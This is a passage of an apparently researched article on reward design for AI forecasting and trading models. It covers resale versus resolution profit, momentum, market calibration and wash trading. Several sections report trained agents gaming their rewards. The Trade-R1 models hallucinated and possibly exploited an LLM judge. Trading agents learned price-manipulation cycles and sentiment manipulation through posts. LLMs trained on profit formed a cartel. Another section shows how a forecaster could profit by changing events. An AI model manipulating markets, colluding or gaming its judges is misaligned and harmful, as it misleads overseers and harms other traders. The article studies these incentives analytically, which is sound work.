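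Jang and colleagues blame the reward, which didn't account for risk or the size of price changes. A trader who correctly predicts nine moves of 0.5% and gets one move of 10% wrong is right 90% of the time but loses about 5.5%. The model never gave a probability, and its profits came from changes in price rather than from holding contracts to resolution, so the experiment doesn't test proper scoring rules.

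## Does profit teach a model to follow trends and sentiment?

Resale profit can teach a model to follow a trend that it should bet against. Suppose an event has a probability of 0.40, so a contract on it is worth 0.40 but trades at 0.50. Enthusiastic traders will probably push the price to 0.60 by next week. A model that buys now and sells at 0.60 earns 0.10 per share, but if it holds the share until the event resolves, it loses 0.10 on average.

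The model's gain comes from the next buyer. If r is the resale price, then:

y − q = (r − q) + (y − r)

The left side is the profit from holding to resolution. The right side is the resale profit plus the profit of the next buyer, who buys the share at the resale price and holds it to resolution. In the example, the averages are −0.10 = 0.10 − 0.20. The next buyer loses 0.20 on average, and the model's reward doesn't include that loss. The resale profit equals the profit from holding on average only when the resale price is right on average. If traders corrected their mistake by next week and the price fell to 0.40, both rewards would favor selling.

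Resale profit can also train a model toward the wrong trade faster than resolution profit trains it toward the right one. Suppose half of the answers in a GRPO group are to buy a share at 0.50 and half are to sell one. If the price reliably rises to 0.60, buying earns 0.10 and selling loses 0.10 every time. With resolution profit, buying gains 0.50 on 40% of such questions and loses 0.50 on the rest, so the large variation makes its average loss of 0.10 hard to detect. Real resale prices are less predictable than in this example.

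| Reward | Best forecast in the example |
|---|---|
| Brier score against the outcome | 0.40 |
| Profit on one share held to resolution | Anything below 0.50 |
| Brier score against next week's price | 0.60 |
| Profit on one share resold next week | Anything above 0.50 |

A more careful betting rule doesn't solve this problem. If buying moves the price to the forecast, as in a market scoring rule, and the model later sells all its shares at r, its profit is:

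2(p − q) × (r − (p + q)/2) = (q − r)² − (p − r)²

This is the earlier formula for resolution profit with r in place of y, so the best forecast is the expected resale price, 0.60. The model no longer exaggerates, but it learns to forecast the resale price instead of the event.

### Beauty contests and bandwagons

In 1936, the economist John Maynard Keynes described the same incentive among professional investors in *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money*. He compared them to entrants in a newspaper competition to pick the six prettiest faces from a hundred photographs. The prize goes to the entrant whose choice is closest to the average choice, so each entrant picks the faces they expect the others to pick, knowing that the others are doing the same.

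Keynes called forecasting the psychology of the market "speculation" and forecasting what an asset will earn over its whole life "enterprise". In these terms, resale profit trains a model for speculation and resolution profit trains it for enterprise. A speculator may pass up a bargain. In Keynes's example, it isn't sensible to pay 25 for an investment worth 30 if it will sell for 20 in three months. Keynes accepted that some investors ignored the crowd and bought for the long term, but he thought this was harder and riskier.

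Speculators can also start a trend and profit from it. *Positive Feedback Investment Strategies and Destabilizing Rational Speculation* (De Long, Shleifer and colleagues, 1989) analyzes a market in which some traders follow trends, buying after prices rise and selling after they fall. Suppose a contract is worth 0.40 and trades at that price. Speculators who know about the trend-followers buy until the price reaches 0.50. The rise attracts the trend-followers, who push the price to 0.60, and the speculators sell to them. In this model, having more well-informed speculators can drive prices further from what assets are worth, whereas economists had usually assumed that such speculators pull prices back.

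That outcome depends on the details of the market. *Is Rational Speculation in the Presence of Positive Feedback Traders Destabilizing* (2023) adds trading dates and another informative signal to the model and finds that speculation can then stabilize or destabilize prices.

*Herd on the Street* (Froot, Scharfstein and Stein, 1992) argues that short-term traders may all study the same signal, even one that has nothing to do with the asset's value. A trader who must sell soon profits from information only if others act on it before the sale, whereas a trader who can hold the asset indefinitely does best with information that nobody else has. A model that reads news could likewise learn which stories excite traders instead of which stories change an event's probability.

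*Diagnostic Bubbles* (Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2018) studies investors who overreact to news. When these investors buy for resale, the price at first rises too little, then overshoots and crashes. Rewarding a model for resale profit would favor buying during most of the rise, even though the asset is underpriced only at the beginning.

### Do prices actually trend?

A model can learn to follow trends only if the prices it trains on have trends, as stock prices often do. Shares that have recently done better than others tend to keep doing better for a while, a pattern economists call momentum. Moskowitz (2021), in *Asset Pricing and Sports Betting*, notes that researchers have found momentum in many markets and periods. They disagree about whether it reflects investors' mistakes or a reward for taking risk. It is hard to settle this from share prices alone, because there is no date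 on which everyone learns what a share was worth.

Sports bets settle when the game ends. Moskowitz analyzed more than 100,000 betting contracts on American basketball, football, baseball and hockey over almost three decades. Between the opening and closing of betting, prices tended to move in favor of teams that had recently played well. The results of the games then completely reversed these moves.

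The pattern in the opening example also appears in real betting data. Before costs, following momentum would have made money for a bettor who bought at the opening price and could resell at the close, but lost money for one who bought at the close and held to the result. Holding from the opening to the result would have roughly broken even, so the opening prices contained little error for momentum to correct. Relative to risk, the effect was about a fifth as large as in financial markets, and betting costs would have wiped out the profit. A training simulation that left out those costs would still reward a model for following momentum.

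Political prediction markets may have no momentum to follow. Quantpedia's *Exploiting Mean-Reversion in Decentralized Prediction Markets* cites an analysis by Clinton and Huang (2025) of more than 2,500 such markets on four platforms. Each day's price change was weakly or negatively correlated with the next day's, so a rise was, if anything, more likely to precede a fall than another rise. Rewarding a model for resale profit there might teach it to bet against recent price moves. Some of the reversal may be prices bouncing between buyers' and sellers' offers, which a real trader couldn't exploit.

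### Trade-R1

Sun, Sun and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trade-R1* that training on market returns turns language models into "momentum machines", which memorize past winners and invent reasons for buying them. To test this, they gave Qwen3-8B a briefing of about 30,000 tokens for each trading day, containing company news, descriptions of price trends and money flows, and comments from executives and market experts. They also assigned it one of 15 investment styles, such as looking for reliable dividends or for troubled companies with new managers. The model then explained its reasoning and picked stocks.

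The reward is a resale profit, calculated as the portfolio's return over the next ten days minus the return of the CSI 300 index of Chinese shares and a trading cost of 0.15% each way. Sun and colleagues trained the model on Chinese shares from July 2024 to June 2025, using GRPO and sampling eight answers at a time. They tested it on Chinese and American shares from July to October 2025.

A year of trading contains only about 24 separate ten-day periods. The 15 styles multiply the number of training examples, but every example from the same day shares the same future prices. A model could therefore earn a high reward by learning which companies did well that year, without learning to interpret news.

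To discourage this, the researchers added a check on the reasoning. A program finds the passages in the briefing that mention each chosen stock and keeps the most relevant ones, which cuts the text to about 10,000 tokens. Another language model, Doubao-seed-1.8, then rates three things from 0 to 1: whether the evidence supports the reasoning, whether the decision follows from the reasoning, and whether the decision fits the evidence. The average of the three ratings is the agreement score, s.

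The researchers combined this score with the market reward, r, in two ways. The first adds them, giving r + 2s. The second multiplies them, with a different formula for gains and losses:

- **If r is positive:** r × (0.5 + s)
- **If r is zero or negative:** r × (2 − s)

Suppose a portfolio beats the index by 4%. With an agreement score of 0.9, the reward is 4 × 1.4 = 5.6, and with a score of 0.2 it is 4 × 0.7 = 2.8. If the portfolio trails the index by 4%, the rewards are −4.4 and −7.2. Better reasoning therefore raises the reward whether the portfolio beats or trails the index.

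Simply multiplying r by s would encourage bad reasoning about losing trades, because a score of 0.2 would shrink a loss of 4 to 0.8. When Sun and colleagues trained a model this way, its agreement score averaged 0.711 on profitable trades and 0.578 on losing ones. With the two-part formula, the score on losing trades was 0.966.

The table shows averages over five random seeds.

| Model | Return, China | Agreement, China | Return, US | Agreement, US |
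|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market index | 17.9% | – | 10.4% | – |
| Untrained | 32.6% | 0.897 | 16.9% | 0.774 |
| Profit only | 37.6% | 0.437 | 12.6% | 0.659 |
| Profit plus agreement | 39.4% | 0.956 | 11.4% | 0.758 |
| Profit multiplied by agreement | 37.8% | 0.974 | 15.3% | 0.777 |

In China, training on profit alone raised the return by five percentage points, but the agreement score fell by half. The rate of hallucination (claims the model made up) rose from 0.019 to 0.225. This is good evidence that profit can reward a decision while the reasoning behind it gets worse, since the reward did not depend on whether the explanation was accurate.

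The high scores of the two models trained with the check are weaker evidence, because their reward included the same kind of score that was used to test their reasoning. They may partly have learned to produce what the judging model scores highly. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that longer training might teach a model to exploit the check. The check's design also affected returns. When the judging model read the whole briefing instead of selected passages, the trained model's return in China was 26.5%, lower than without training.

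Another weakness of the two-part formula is that it also rewards volatility. At an agreement score of 0.97, it multiplies gains by 1.47 and losses by 1.03. A portfolio that is equally likely to beat or trail the index by 4% earns an average reward of 0.88, although its average excess return is zero. In China, the largest fall in portfolio value was 12.0% for the model trained on this reward and 9.8% for the untrained model. However, the portfolio of the model trained on the sum of profit and agreement fell almost exactly as far as the first, so the formula may not be the cause.

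### Did Trade-R1 become a momentum machine?

Sun and colleagues don't report any measure of momentum. They could have checked how the chosen stocks had performed before the model picked them, or compared the model's returns with those of a simple strategy that buys recent winners. Without either check, calling the model a "momentum machine" is a guess about why it made money.

The phrase also covers two different behaviors. A model that follows momentum uses the recent price trends in its briefing to buy whatever is rising, which it could do in any country. A model that memorizes winners buys particular companies because they did well during training, and what it learned about Chinese companies would help little in the US. The profit-only model gained in China and did worse than the untrained model in the US, which fits memorization better than momentum. Momentum could still explain the result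 if it was profitable in China and unprofitable in the US during those months.

The test is also weak evidence about returns, because it covered four months in which the Chinese index rose 17.9% and the American one 10.4%. Subtracting the index's return doesn't fully remove the effect of a rising market, because some stocks tend to rise more than the index when it rises and fall more when it falls. A model that learned to prefer such stocks would look skillful until the market fell. In both markets, the index had a better Sharpe ratio than every version of Qwen, trained or untrained.

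None of the three trained models beat the untrained one on American shares. The best trailed it by 1.6 percentage points, well within the variation between seeds, and the profit-only model trailed it by 4.3 points. So the reasoning check may have limited the damage from training on Chinese shares, but it didn't produce a skill that carried over to American ones.

### A forecaster that can beat momentum

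In *Can Language Models Learn to Forecast Stock Prices?*, Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared their models with momentum. The models use tools to look up prices, indicators, rankings and news for large American companies, then forecast a stock's return over a period of 1 to 126 trading days. The researchers trained the models first on example investigations, then with reinforcement learning.

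The reward depends on the later price but isn't a trading profit. A forecast scores 0 if its direction is wrong and up to 100 if its direction is right, depending on how close the predicted move is to the actual one. For example, forecasting a 3% rise scores 75 if the price rises 5%.

A good score on this measure doesn't guarantee a profit. Suppose a stock has a 60% chance of rising 1% and a 40% chance of falling 5%. Forecasting a 1% rise scores 60 on average and forecasting a 5% fall scores 40, so the best-scoring forecast is a rise. But someone who bought the stock would lose 1.4% on average.

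The table compares the models on two sets of questions. For the first, the researchers kept only questions where the evidence available at the time pointed towards what later happened. The second contains every candidate question from the last test period, March to June 2026.

| Forecaster | Selected questions, all periods | All questions, last period |
|---|---|---|
| Trained 30-billion-parameter model | 54.7 | 35.2 |
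| Trained 8-billion-parameter model | 47.0 | 25.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 48.0 | 25.3 |
| GPT-5.6 | 45.5 | 26.6 |
| Simple momentum rule | 42.0 | 28.3 |

The second column is the fairer test, because nobody can know in advance which questions will turn out to be predictable. The momentum rule beat the smaller trained model and both general-purpose models in that column. The larger trained model beat momentum by 6.8 points, so it had probably learned more than this rule.

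Training also changed where the smaller model looked for evidence. Queries about the stock's own price and technical indicators fell from 80% of the total to 51%, while the share about news tripled to 18% and the share about rankings and the wider market doubled to 31%. The drop in price queries may not mean the model moved away from trend-following, because rankings can show which stocks have recently done best, and investors often use them to follow momentum. Removing news from the tools lowered the model's score on the selected questions only from 47.0 to 44.3, so the model depended mostly on other evidence.

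Guo and colleagues' results are better evidence on momentum than Trade-R1's because they include a momentum rule for comparison, although the researchers didn't simulate a portfolio with trading costs. The results suggest that training on later prices doesn't have to produce a model that only follows trends, but the smaller model's result on the full set gives little reason to use that model instead of the rule.

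### When following a trend is the right answer

A rising price can be evidence that an event has become more likely. Suppose news raises an event's probability from 0.40 to 0.55, but traders react slowly, so the price is 0.45 today and 0.50 tomorrow. A model that buys today because the price is rising earns 0.05 if it sells tomorrow and 0.10 on average if it holds to resolution. A model trained on the Brier score would also score better if it treated the rise as a sign that the price is still too low. Following a trend is a mistake only when the trend moves the price away from the true probability, as it did in the sports bets.

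A proper scoring rule also rewards trend-following when the question is about a future price. In the opening example, the question might be whether the contract will trade above 0.55 next week. If enthusiasm makes that 80% likely, the Brier score rewards a forecast of 0.80, and a model that ignores the enthusiasm scores worse. Many ordinary forecasting questions, such as whether Bitcoin will pass a certain price by Friday, also involve predicting sentiment.

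Whether the reward depends on the event or a later price therefore matters more here than whether it is a score or a profit. A developer who wants probabilities for elections or product launches can hold every position to resolution, and following enthusiasm that has nothing to do with the event will then earn the model nothing on average. A developer training a model to trade shares can't do this. Rewarding returns over longer periods gives prices more time to correct, but it also leaves fewer independent examples to learn from.

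### Moving the price

Besides predicting other traders, the model can earn a reward by influencing them if the market reacts to its trades. This problem arises in live trading and in simulated markets, but not in training on past prices, because the model's trades can't change them.

Traders can move real prediction markets. *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers traded towards yes in one group of markets and towards no in another. In one set of markets, prices in the two groups initially differed by 8 percentage points. The gap shrank substantially as other traders responded, but it remained on every day with data.

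Moving a price isn't profitable by itself. If a model buys until the price rises from 0.50 to 0.60, it pays an average of 0.55 per share, and selling the shares pushes the price back down, so it also sells at an average of 0.55. It profits if trend-followers lift the price to 0.70 before it sells, because it then gets an average of 0.65. A carelessly designed reward can encourage the model to move prices even without trend-followers. If the developer rewards changes in the account's value and values each share at the latest price of 0.60, the model appears to have gained 0.05 per share as soon as it stops buying.

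Zhou, Chen and Wei (2026) showed in *Square-Root Price Impact Is Necessary for Endogenous Manipulation Cycles in Learning-Agent Markets* that even a tiny program can discover such a strategy. They optimized a neural network with 530 parameters, not a language model, for its total return over 2,000 simulated days in a market with 20,000 small traders who follow recent price changes.

The network learned to buy for about 26 days and then push the price up for 38 days by buying and selling at the same time. It sold its shares over the next 130 days, waited for the price to settle, and started again. It completed between 8 and 11 cycles, and its return averaged 37.7% over 20 runs. Nobody programmed the cycle, but the researchers gave the network the ability to raise the price by trading with itself. When they removed the effect of this self-trading on the price, the cycles continued and the return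 rose slightly.

These results depend on how the simulated price responds to trades. In the simulation, an order four times as large moves the price only twice as much. In a simplified mathematical version of the market, lasting cycles disappear if the price moves in proportion to order size. Xia and colleagues warn more generally that trading programs can exploit quirks of a simulator and then fail badly in real markets.

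### Swaying other traders with posts

Byrd (2025), in *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents*, gave a trading program control over a language model. The program was a small neural network trained by reinforcement learning, with the percentage change in its portfolio's value as the reward. At each step, it chose how many shares to trade and the mood of a social media post about the stock, from extremely negative to extremely positive. The language model, Llama 3.2, which received no training in the experiment, then wrote the post. Another simulated trader read the posts and bought or sold according to their sentiment.

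No one instructed the program to mislead anyone, and it had no information about what its mood setting did. Its average profit across nine stocks was about $533 a day without posts and about $803 with them, and profit rose for seven of the nine. Byrd concludes that the program learned to manipulate the other trader's mood for profit.

The evidence for this is suggestive but not strong. Profits varied by thousands of dollars from one trial to the next, and Byrd tested the program on the same hour of trading it had trained on. The trader who read the posts lost only about $2 a day more than before, while the program gained $270 more. The program could have made the rest from the simulation's replayed historical orders if the other trader's purchases moved the price in the program's favor, but chance could also explain part of the gain.

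### Learning to collude

In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) used GRPO to train language models on profit. The models had 0.6 billion to 4 billion parameters and played two games. In one, two firms repeatedly set prices for competing products. In the other, two traders learn what an asset is worth and decide how much of it to buy or sell.

High profits alone don't prove collusion. A cartel lasts only if its members punish anyone who cheats, so the researchers copied a running game, forced one player to cut its price, and checked whether the other retaliated. The results depended on the opponent during training:

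- **A copy of itself:** The main model, Qwen3-0.6B, learned to add a fixed amount to its costs. It charged about the competitive price and ignored its rival.
- **A rival that copied its last price:** The model learned to keep prices at the monopoly level but never punished a cut.
- **A rival that often undercut it:** The model learned to match each cut. When two copies of a model trained this way played each other, they could earn about 1.5 times the competitive profit, and in four of nine runs, a 10% price cut cost the firm that made it more than it gained.

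The last result is the most worrying, because the models learned only to respond to a cheating rival, yet they formed a working cartel when paired with copies of themselves. The cartel was also fragile, since price cuts of up to 5% were still profitable, and two of the nine runs had price wars between the copies.

In the trading game, one pair of models earned as much as a cartel would, but without colluding. Each had learned to set its order size to the number its prompt gave as the asset's value, which happened to be profitable. The models did the same when trading alone, and neither reacted when the other traded more aggressively.

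Collusion would also make market prices less informative, because in this game members of a cartel would trade about a quarter less than competing traders. Profit would then reward them for keeping information out of the price, which would defeat the purpose of a forecasting market.

### Forecasts that change the event

A trader who holds a position until it resolves has no incentive to sway other traders' opinions to get a better resale price, but can still profit by changing the event itself. For example, a bettor who has backed one team can gain by bribing the other team's players. Moskowitz lists several alleged cases, including the 1919 World Series, and considers them extremely rare.

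Scoring rules have the same weakness. A forecaster who has given an event a probability of 0.90 scores better if they can make it happen, and the forecast alone may cause the event. Suppose a widely trusted model forecasts whether a bank will fail, and worried customers withdraw their money when the forecast is high. The bank's true probability of failure is 0.10 after a forecast of 0, 0.50 after a forecast of 0.50 and 0.90 after a forecast of 1, and it rises steadily in between.

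A forecast of 0.50 is the only one that matches the true probability it produces, but its expected Brier score of 0.25 is the worst of any forecast. Forecasts of 0 and 1 each have an expected score of 0.10 because they make the outcome easier to predict, so the Brier score rewards the model equally for saving the bank and for destroying it.

Training on live questions could give a model an incentive to influence outcomes, if people see its forecasts and act on them before the questions resolve. Training on past questions doesn't create this incentive, since a new forecast can't change an old outcome.

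## How close market prices are to the truth

Market prices are usually good forecasts, but their errors vary with the subject and with the time left before an event resolves. Researchers measure these errors by comparing large groups of prices with what happened.

The largest comparison, by Dickerson, Shinitzky and colleagues, appeared in PNAS in 2026, after a preprint titled *The knowability of the future*. It covers about one million resolved contracts and questions from Polymarket, Kalshi, Manifold and Metaculus, on twelve subjects, with forecasts made hours to years ahead. Events forecast at p% happened about p% of the time. According to the published abstract, closer analysis also found systematic errors in "highly consequential areas".

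Tabarrok (2026) comments "Can't beat that" in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate*. Decker (2026) argues in *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?* that calibration is a weak standard because it doesn't measure how well forecasts separate events that happen from events that don't (discrimination).

Pooling subjects can also hide errors. Suppose political events priced at 0.70 happen 80% of the time and weather events at the same price happen 60% of the time. With equal numbers of each, the pooled prices would look perfectly calibrated. A model trained on those prices would still learn both errors, because it can tell political questions from weather questions.

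### Prices compared with other forecasts

Decker therefore compared Brier scores and found that markets consistently beat every alternative except sports betting odds, which are market prices too.

Kalshi's temperature markets provide a detailed test. Each contract covers a narrow band for the next day's high temperature in one city, such as 82–83°F. *Prediction Markets Beat the Weather Forecast on Tomorrow's High Temperature* (Crosier, 2026) combined the prices of all the bands into an expected temperature for each of 7,590 city-days up to August 2026. In six of seven American cities, this estimate beat the National Blend of Models, the most accurate single public forecast. The exception was Miami, where the weather is easier to forecast.

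Across all seven cities, the market's typical error after its first hour of trading was 2.44°F, about 10% lower than the National Blend's 2.70°F. When Crosier compared the market with a weighted blend of six public forecasts, its error was only 3% lower. Most of the traders' advantage over the National Blend could therefore have come from combining public forecasts. A developer can still use the market price to get a good combination without building one.

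*Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) reports that Kalshi was more accurate than every poll-based model in the national presidential, state and Senate races of the 2024 US elections. Kalshi also correctly forecast every Federal Reserve interest rate decision in a study reported by Fortune (2026). Both records depend on few independent events. The election results all came from one night, and the professional forecasters in the interest rate study also got every decision right except the one in September 2024.

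Researchers have struggled to improve on the latest price with statistical models. Jia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Forecasting Economy*, trained nine models on the trading histories of Polymarket contracts. The last price had a Brier score of 0.162 and a log score of −0.474, while the best results from any model were 0.173 and −0.522. The test included only 18 markets, so the 95% interval for the price's Brier score is wide, from 0.099 to 0.231. None of the nine was a language model that could read the news.

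Jia and colleagues' basketball test is stronger evidence because it covers 1,136 markets from the 2026 season. Pregame prices had a calibration error of 0.0275, and recalibrating them helped little. A model trained to adjust the prices didn't make them more accurate, and trading on its adjustments lost money.

Language models do better against the market price when a market has just opened. In *TimeSeek*, Lee, Mostafa and Shastri (2026) gave ten models web search but not the price, and had them forecast 150 Kalshi questions at five points between each market's opening and closing. Just after opening, four of the ten had a better Brier score than the market, and Claude Opus 4.5's was 17% better. Just before closing, all ten had worse scores than the market, and Claude's was 83% worse. Seven of the ten beat the market when its price was between 0.40 and 0.60. Newer models have done better.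 In Gu and colleagues' tests, five of the 18 forecasters outscored the market overall.

Developers who want accuracy should prefer late market prices, but these are a poor test of forecasting skill because much of the uncertainty has been resolved by then.

### Long shots

Bettors have overpaid for unlikely outcomes and underpaid for likely ones since long before prediction markets existed. Economists call this the favorite–longshot bias.

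*Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) examined more than 300,000 Kalshi contracts and found that cheap contracts won far less often than buyers needed to break even after fees, while expensive ones earned small profits. Jon Becker's *The microstructure of wealth transfer in prediction markets* analyzed 72.1 million Kalshi trades from 2021 to 2025 and found that contracts priced at 5 cents won 4.18% of the time. That price was only 0.8 percentage points too high, but buyers lost 16% of their stake on average. Buyers of "yes" at 1 cent lost 41%, although the price was wrong by less than half a percentage point.

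On Polymarket, the result depends on how researchers weight the contracts. In *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026) studied 588 million trades between November 2022 and March 2026. The table shows their results for purchases below 10 cents. A positive probability error means the events happened more often than the prices implied.

| Weighting | Average return if held to resolution | Average probability error |
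|---|---|---|
| Every dollar counts equally | −19.3% | −0.23 points |
| Every contract counts equally | −6.3% | +0.24 points |
| Every group of related contracts counts equally | +4.1% | +0.20 points |

The second row has a negative return and a positive probability error because a given error costs a larger share of the stake when the price is lower. The loss in the first row is uncertain, with a 95% interval from −47% to +8%. Buyers of long shots lost 46% of their money in politics and 13% in cryptocurrency, but had no clear loss in sports. Fees don't explain the bias, since Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe also found losses in markets without fees.

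The second row matters most for crowd matching, because developers usually count each contract once. The average error in that row is about a quarter of a percentage point, which would hardly affect a model's Brier score. The long-shot bias is mainly a problem for traders.

### Subject and time to resolution

Errors in the middle of the price range can be much larger. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026) measured calibration on 327,000 Kalshi and Polymarket contracts up to the end of 2025. The measure is a slope that multiplies the log odds of the price p, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). A slope of 1 means prices need no correction. Prices are too close to 50% if the slope is above 1 and too extreme if it is below 1.

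A price of 0.70 has log odds of 0.85. For political contracts on Kalshi with a week to a month left, the slope was 1.83. Multiplying the log odds by this slope gives corrected log odds of 1.55, or a probability of 0.82. The table gives the same conversion for other subjects and times, leaving out any general tilt toward "yes" or "no".

| Kalshi contracts priced at 0.70 | 3–6 hours left | One week to one month left | More than a month left |
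|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Sports | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| Cryptocurrency | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Weather | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.76 |

Political prices were also too close to 50% on Polymarket, but less so than on Kalshi, with an average slope of 1.31 compared with 1.64. These estimates are less certain than they would be with the same number of independent trades, because many trades are in the same contract and many political contracts depend on the same election.

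Prices in weather markets become too extreme shortly before resolution. *Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* (2026) reports that cheap contracts were overpriced by less than 0.01 when the day's peak temperature was 48 hours away. Six hours before the peak, expensive contracts were overpriced by about 0.10, which is the opposite of the usual pattern, where favorites are underpriced.

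This is consistent with Crosier's result. If traders give the 82–83°F band a probability of 0.80 when it should be 0.70, the expected temperature may hardly change. Kalshi's traders could therefore beat the weather service's forecast of the temperature and still be too confident about the band. A model trained on the contract prices would learn that overconfidence.

Developers could correct prices with slopes like Le's before training on them, but the corrections may go out of date. Whelan predicts in *Presentation on Prediction Markets and their Future* that biases in prediction markets will decline.

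### Thin, stale and faked trading

Markets with little trading can be less accurate than simple formulas. *Prediction Markets Underperform Simple Baselines For Infectious Disease Forecasting* (Dudley and Magdaleno, 2026) examined 16 Polymarket markets on American flu hospitalizations from January to May 2026, each with roughly $15,000 to $25,000 of trading a week. The market did worse than most of the individual models in a forecasting project run by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and worse than the project's combined forecast. The mix of market and combined forecast with the best Brier score gave the market zero weight.

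Monthly measles markets were less accurate than a standard statistical model that used only past case counts. Some flu prices were also plainly wrong. The flu contracts covered a running total, which cannot fall, yet traders in the first market gave a combined probability of 7.8% to totals below the latest count. The study covers one platform and at most one season of each disease, but it shows a price can be wrong in ways a developer could catch with a simple check.

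Low volume also hurt Kalshi's markets on individual House districts, which ran for only six days in 2024. However, Decker found no general tendency for larger markets to be more accurate. To test whether money itself improves accuracy, Decker relied on Polymarket traders' tendency to spend their winnings in other markets they already follow. Whether they win is partly luck, so some markets receive extra money for reasons unrelated to their own questions. This extra money did not change prices or accuracy in the short run. Decker adds that the prospect of a larger market may still attract better forecasters, which the disease markets may have lacked.

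In a thin market, the last traded price may also be out of date. If the last trade was on Monday and important news came out on Wednesday, a model that is given the news on Thursday and trained to match Monday's price learns to ignore the news.

The gap between buying and selling prices adds another error. If traders offer to buy a share at $0.30 and to sell one at $0.38, the last trade could have been at either price, and the midpoint of $0.34 is only a guess at what traders believe. In the Dallas rainfall market that Gu and colleagues described, a yes share cost $0.98 and a no share $0.05, so buying both cost $1.03 for a guaranteed payout of $1.

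Developers can exclude thin markets by setting a minimum trading volume, but traders can fake volume through wash trading. They buy and sell without changing their overall position, often by trading with partners or with other accounts they control. In *Network-Based Detection of Wash Trading*, Sirolly, Ma and colleagues (2026) looked for groups of accounts that traded almost entirely with one another. They estimate that wash trading on Polymarket began to rise in July 2024 and peaked at nearly 60% of volume that December.

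The researchers stress that these are estimates (Fortune, 2025). Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe used a simpler test that flagged buyers who traded mostly with a few partners. Those buyers accounted for only 3.9% of the money spent over more than three years. Wash trades at the current price don't necessarily make that price less accurate, but they can inflate a thin market's volume enough to pass a volume filter.

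### One biased price under each reward

Suppose the true probability is 0.30 and the price is 0.34. The three rewards treat this error differently.

| Reward | Best forecast | Average effect of answering 0.30 instead of 0.34 |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the price | 0.34 | Reward falls by 0.0016 |
| Brier score against the outcome | 0.30 | Reward rises by 0.0016 |
| Profit on one share held to resolution | Anything below 0.34 | Profit rises from 0 to 0.04 |

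Crowd matching teaches the model the market's error, and resolution profit rewards the model for betting against that error. The outcome score doesn't depend on the price, so the best forecast would still be 0.30 if the price were 0.20 or 0.50.

Trading costs may keep a profit reward from correcting the long-shot bias. In Becker's data, someone who sells a 5-cent contract gains 0.8 cents on average, which is less than the one-cent trading cost in Turtel and colleagues' simulations.

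### How many outcomes it takes to beat a biased price

Outcomes are unbiased but noisy, so a slightly wrong price can be the better target when there are few questions. Suppose a developer has n independent questions, all with a true probability of 0.30 and a price of 0.34. The average of their outcomes has an expected squared error of:

0.30 × 0.70 / n = 0.21/n

The price has a squared error of 0.04² = 0.0016 however many questions there are. The two are equal when:

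n = 0.21 / 0.0016 ≈ 131

With 20 questions, the average outcome has an expected squared error of 0.0105, more than six times the price's. With 1,000 questions, that error falls to 0.00021, about an eighth of the price's. Random errors in individual prices make little difference because they also average out. If prices varied around 0.34 with a standard deviation of 0.05, the average price and the average outcome would have the same expected squared error at 130 questions.

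The break-even number depends heavily on the size of the bias. The table applies the same formula to the errors Becker and Le found.

| Example | Price | True probability | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalshi contracts at 5 cents | 0.05 | 0.0418 | 596 |
| The example above | 0.34 | 0.30 | 131 |
| Kalshi weather, 3–6 hours left | 0.70 | 0.65 | 91 |
| Kalshi politics, one week to one month left | 0.70 | 0.82 | 10 |

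These numbers are only a guide for training a language model, which learns from many partly similar questions instead of averaging identical ones. They also assume that the questions are independent, but a single polling error can affect contracts on all fifty states in an election. In the main example, if every pair of outcomes had a correlation of just 0.01, the expected squared error of the outcome average would never fall below 0.01 × 0.21 = 0.0021, so no number of questions would be enough to beat the price. Training on a single year of events could cause this problem, since one surprise, such as a war, can affect many questions.

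Rare events, such as presidential elections, may have only a few comparable cases. With ten independent cases and a true probability of 0.30, the average of the outcomes is typically off by about 0.145, so the market price is the better target unless its error is larger than that. This is a strong reason to use prices where outcomes are scarce, but only if the traders are well informed, and the flu and measles markets suggest that they sometimes aren't.

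Averaging outcomes creates another difficulty when the events are also very unlikely. If the true probability is 0.02 and the price is 0.06, then by the formula the average outcome is as accurate as the price after only about 12 questions. But there is a 78% chance that none of those 12 events happens, which would make the average 0. A forecast of 0 has a small squared error, but its log score is minus infinity the first time such an event happens.

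Prices for such events can also change quickly. After an outbreak of hantavirus on a cruise ship in May 2026, Polymarket traders put the chance of the World Health Organization declaring a hantavirus pandemic that year at 19%, according to Scientific American's *How prediction markets could forecast the future of science*. The price later fell to 5%. The fall may have partly corrected an overreaction and partly reflected new information, but we can't tell from one outcome how much was due to each.

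### What happens as AI traders multiply

The past accuracy of market prices may be a poor guide to their future accuracy if AI systems do more of the trading. *The opposing informational effects of AI trading* (Shimao, November 2026) argues that prices will then reflect less new private information but more analysis of public data.

In Shimao's example, one investor visits a supplier and learns that orders are unexpectedly strong, while another uses AI to find a subtle pattern in published reports. If the first investor also gets a better AI that can already infer strong sales from the reports, the supplier's news changes this investor's forecast less. The investor then trades less on the news, so less of it reaches the price. But trades based on the AI's analysis also move the price toward what the reports imply, which helps people who can't do that analysis themselves.

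Shimao proves that both effects can occur together and calculates their size in a model market. As advanced AI spreads, prices contain about 13% less information beyond what the best public analysis provides, but they give about 36% more information to an observer with weaker tools. In a separate simulation with trained neural networks, seeing the price became 12.4% more useful to the weaker forecaster and 6.8% less useful to the stronger one.

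Tests outside the simulations show related patterns, though none used prediction markets. Across 58,807 quarterly company results, adding share prices and other market data reduced a simple model's squared error by 0.60% and a richer model's by 0.14%. Shimao also gave two language models the same hypothetical private estimate of a company's earnings. The newer model, GPT-6.1 Sol, changed its forecast about 6% less than GPT-5.2 did.

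If these effects carry over to prediction markets, matching the crowd would become more useful for training small models, which could learn from stronger models' analysis through the price, and less useful for training models that can already do that analysis. Profit rewards would also weaken, because competitors' trades would already have corrected many of the errors a better model could exploit. In the neural network simulation, the benefit of upgrading to the stronger model fell by 44% as more traders adopted it.

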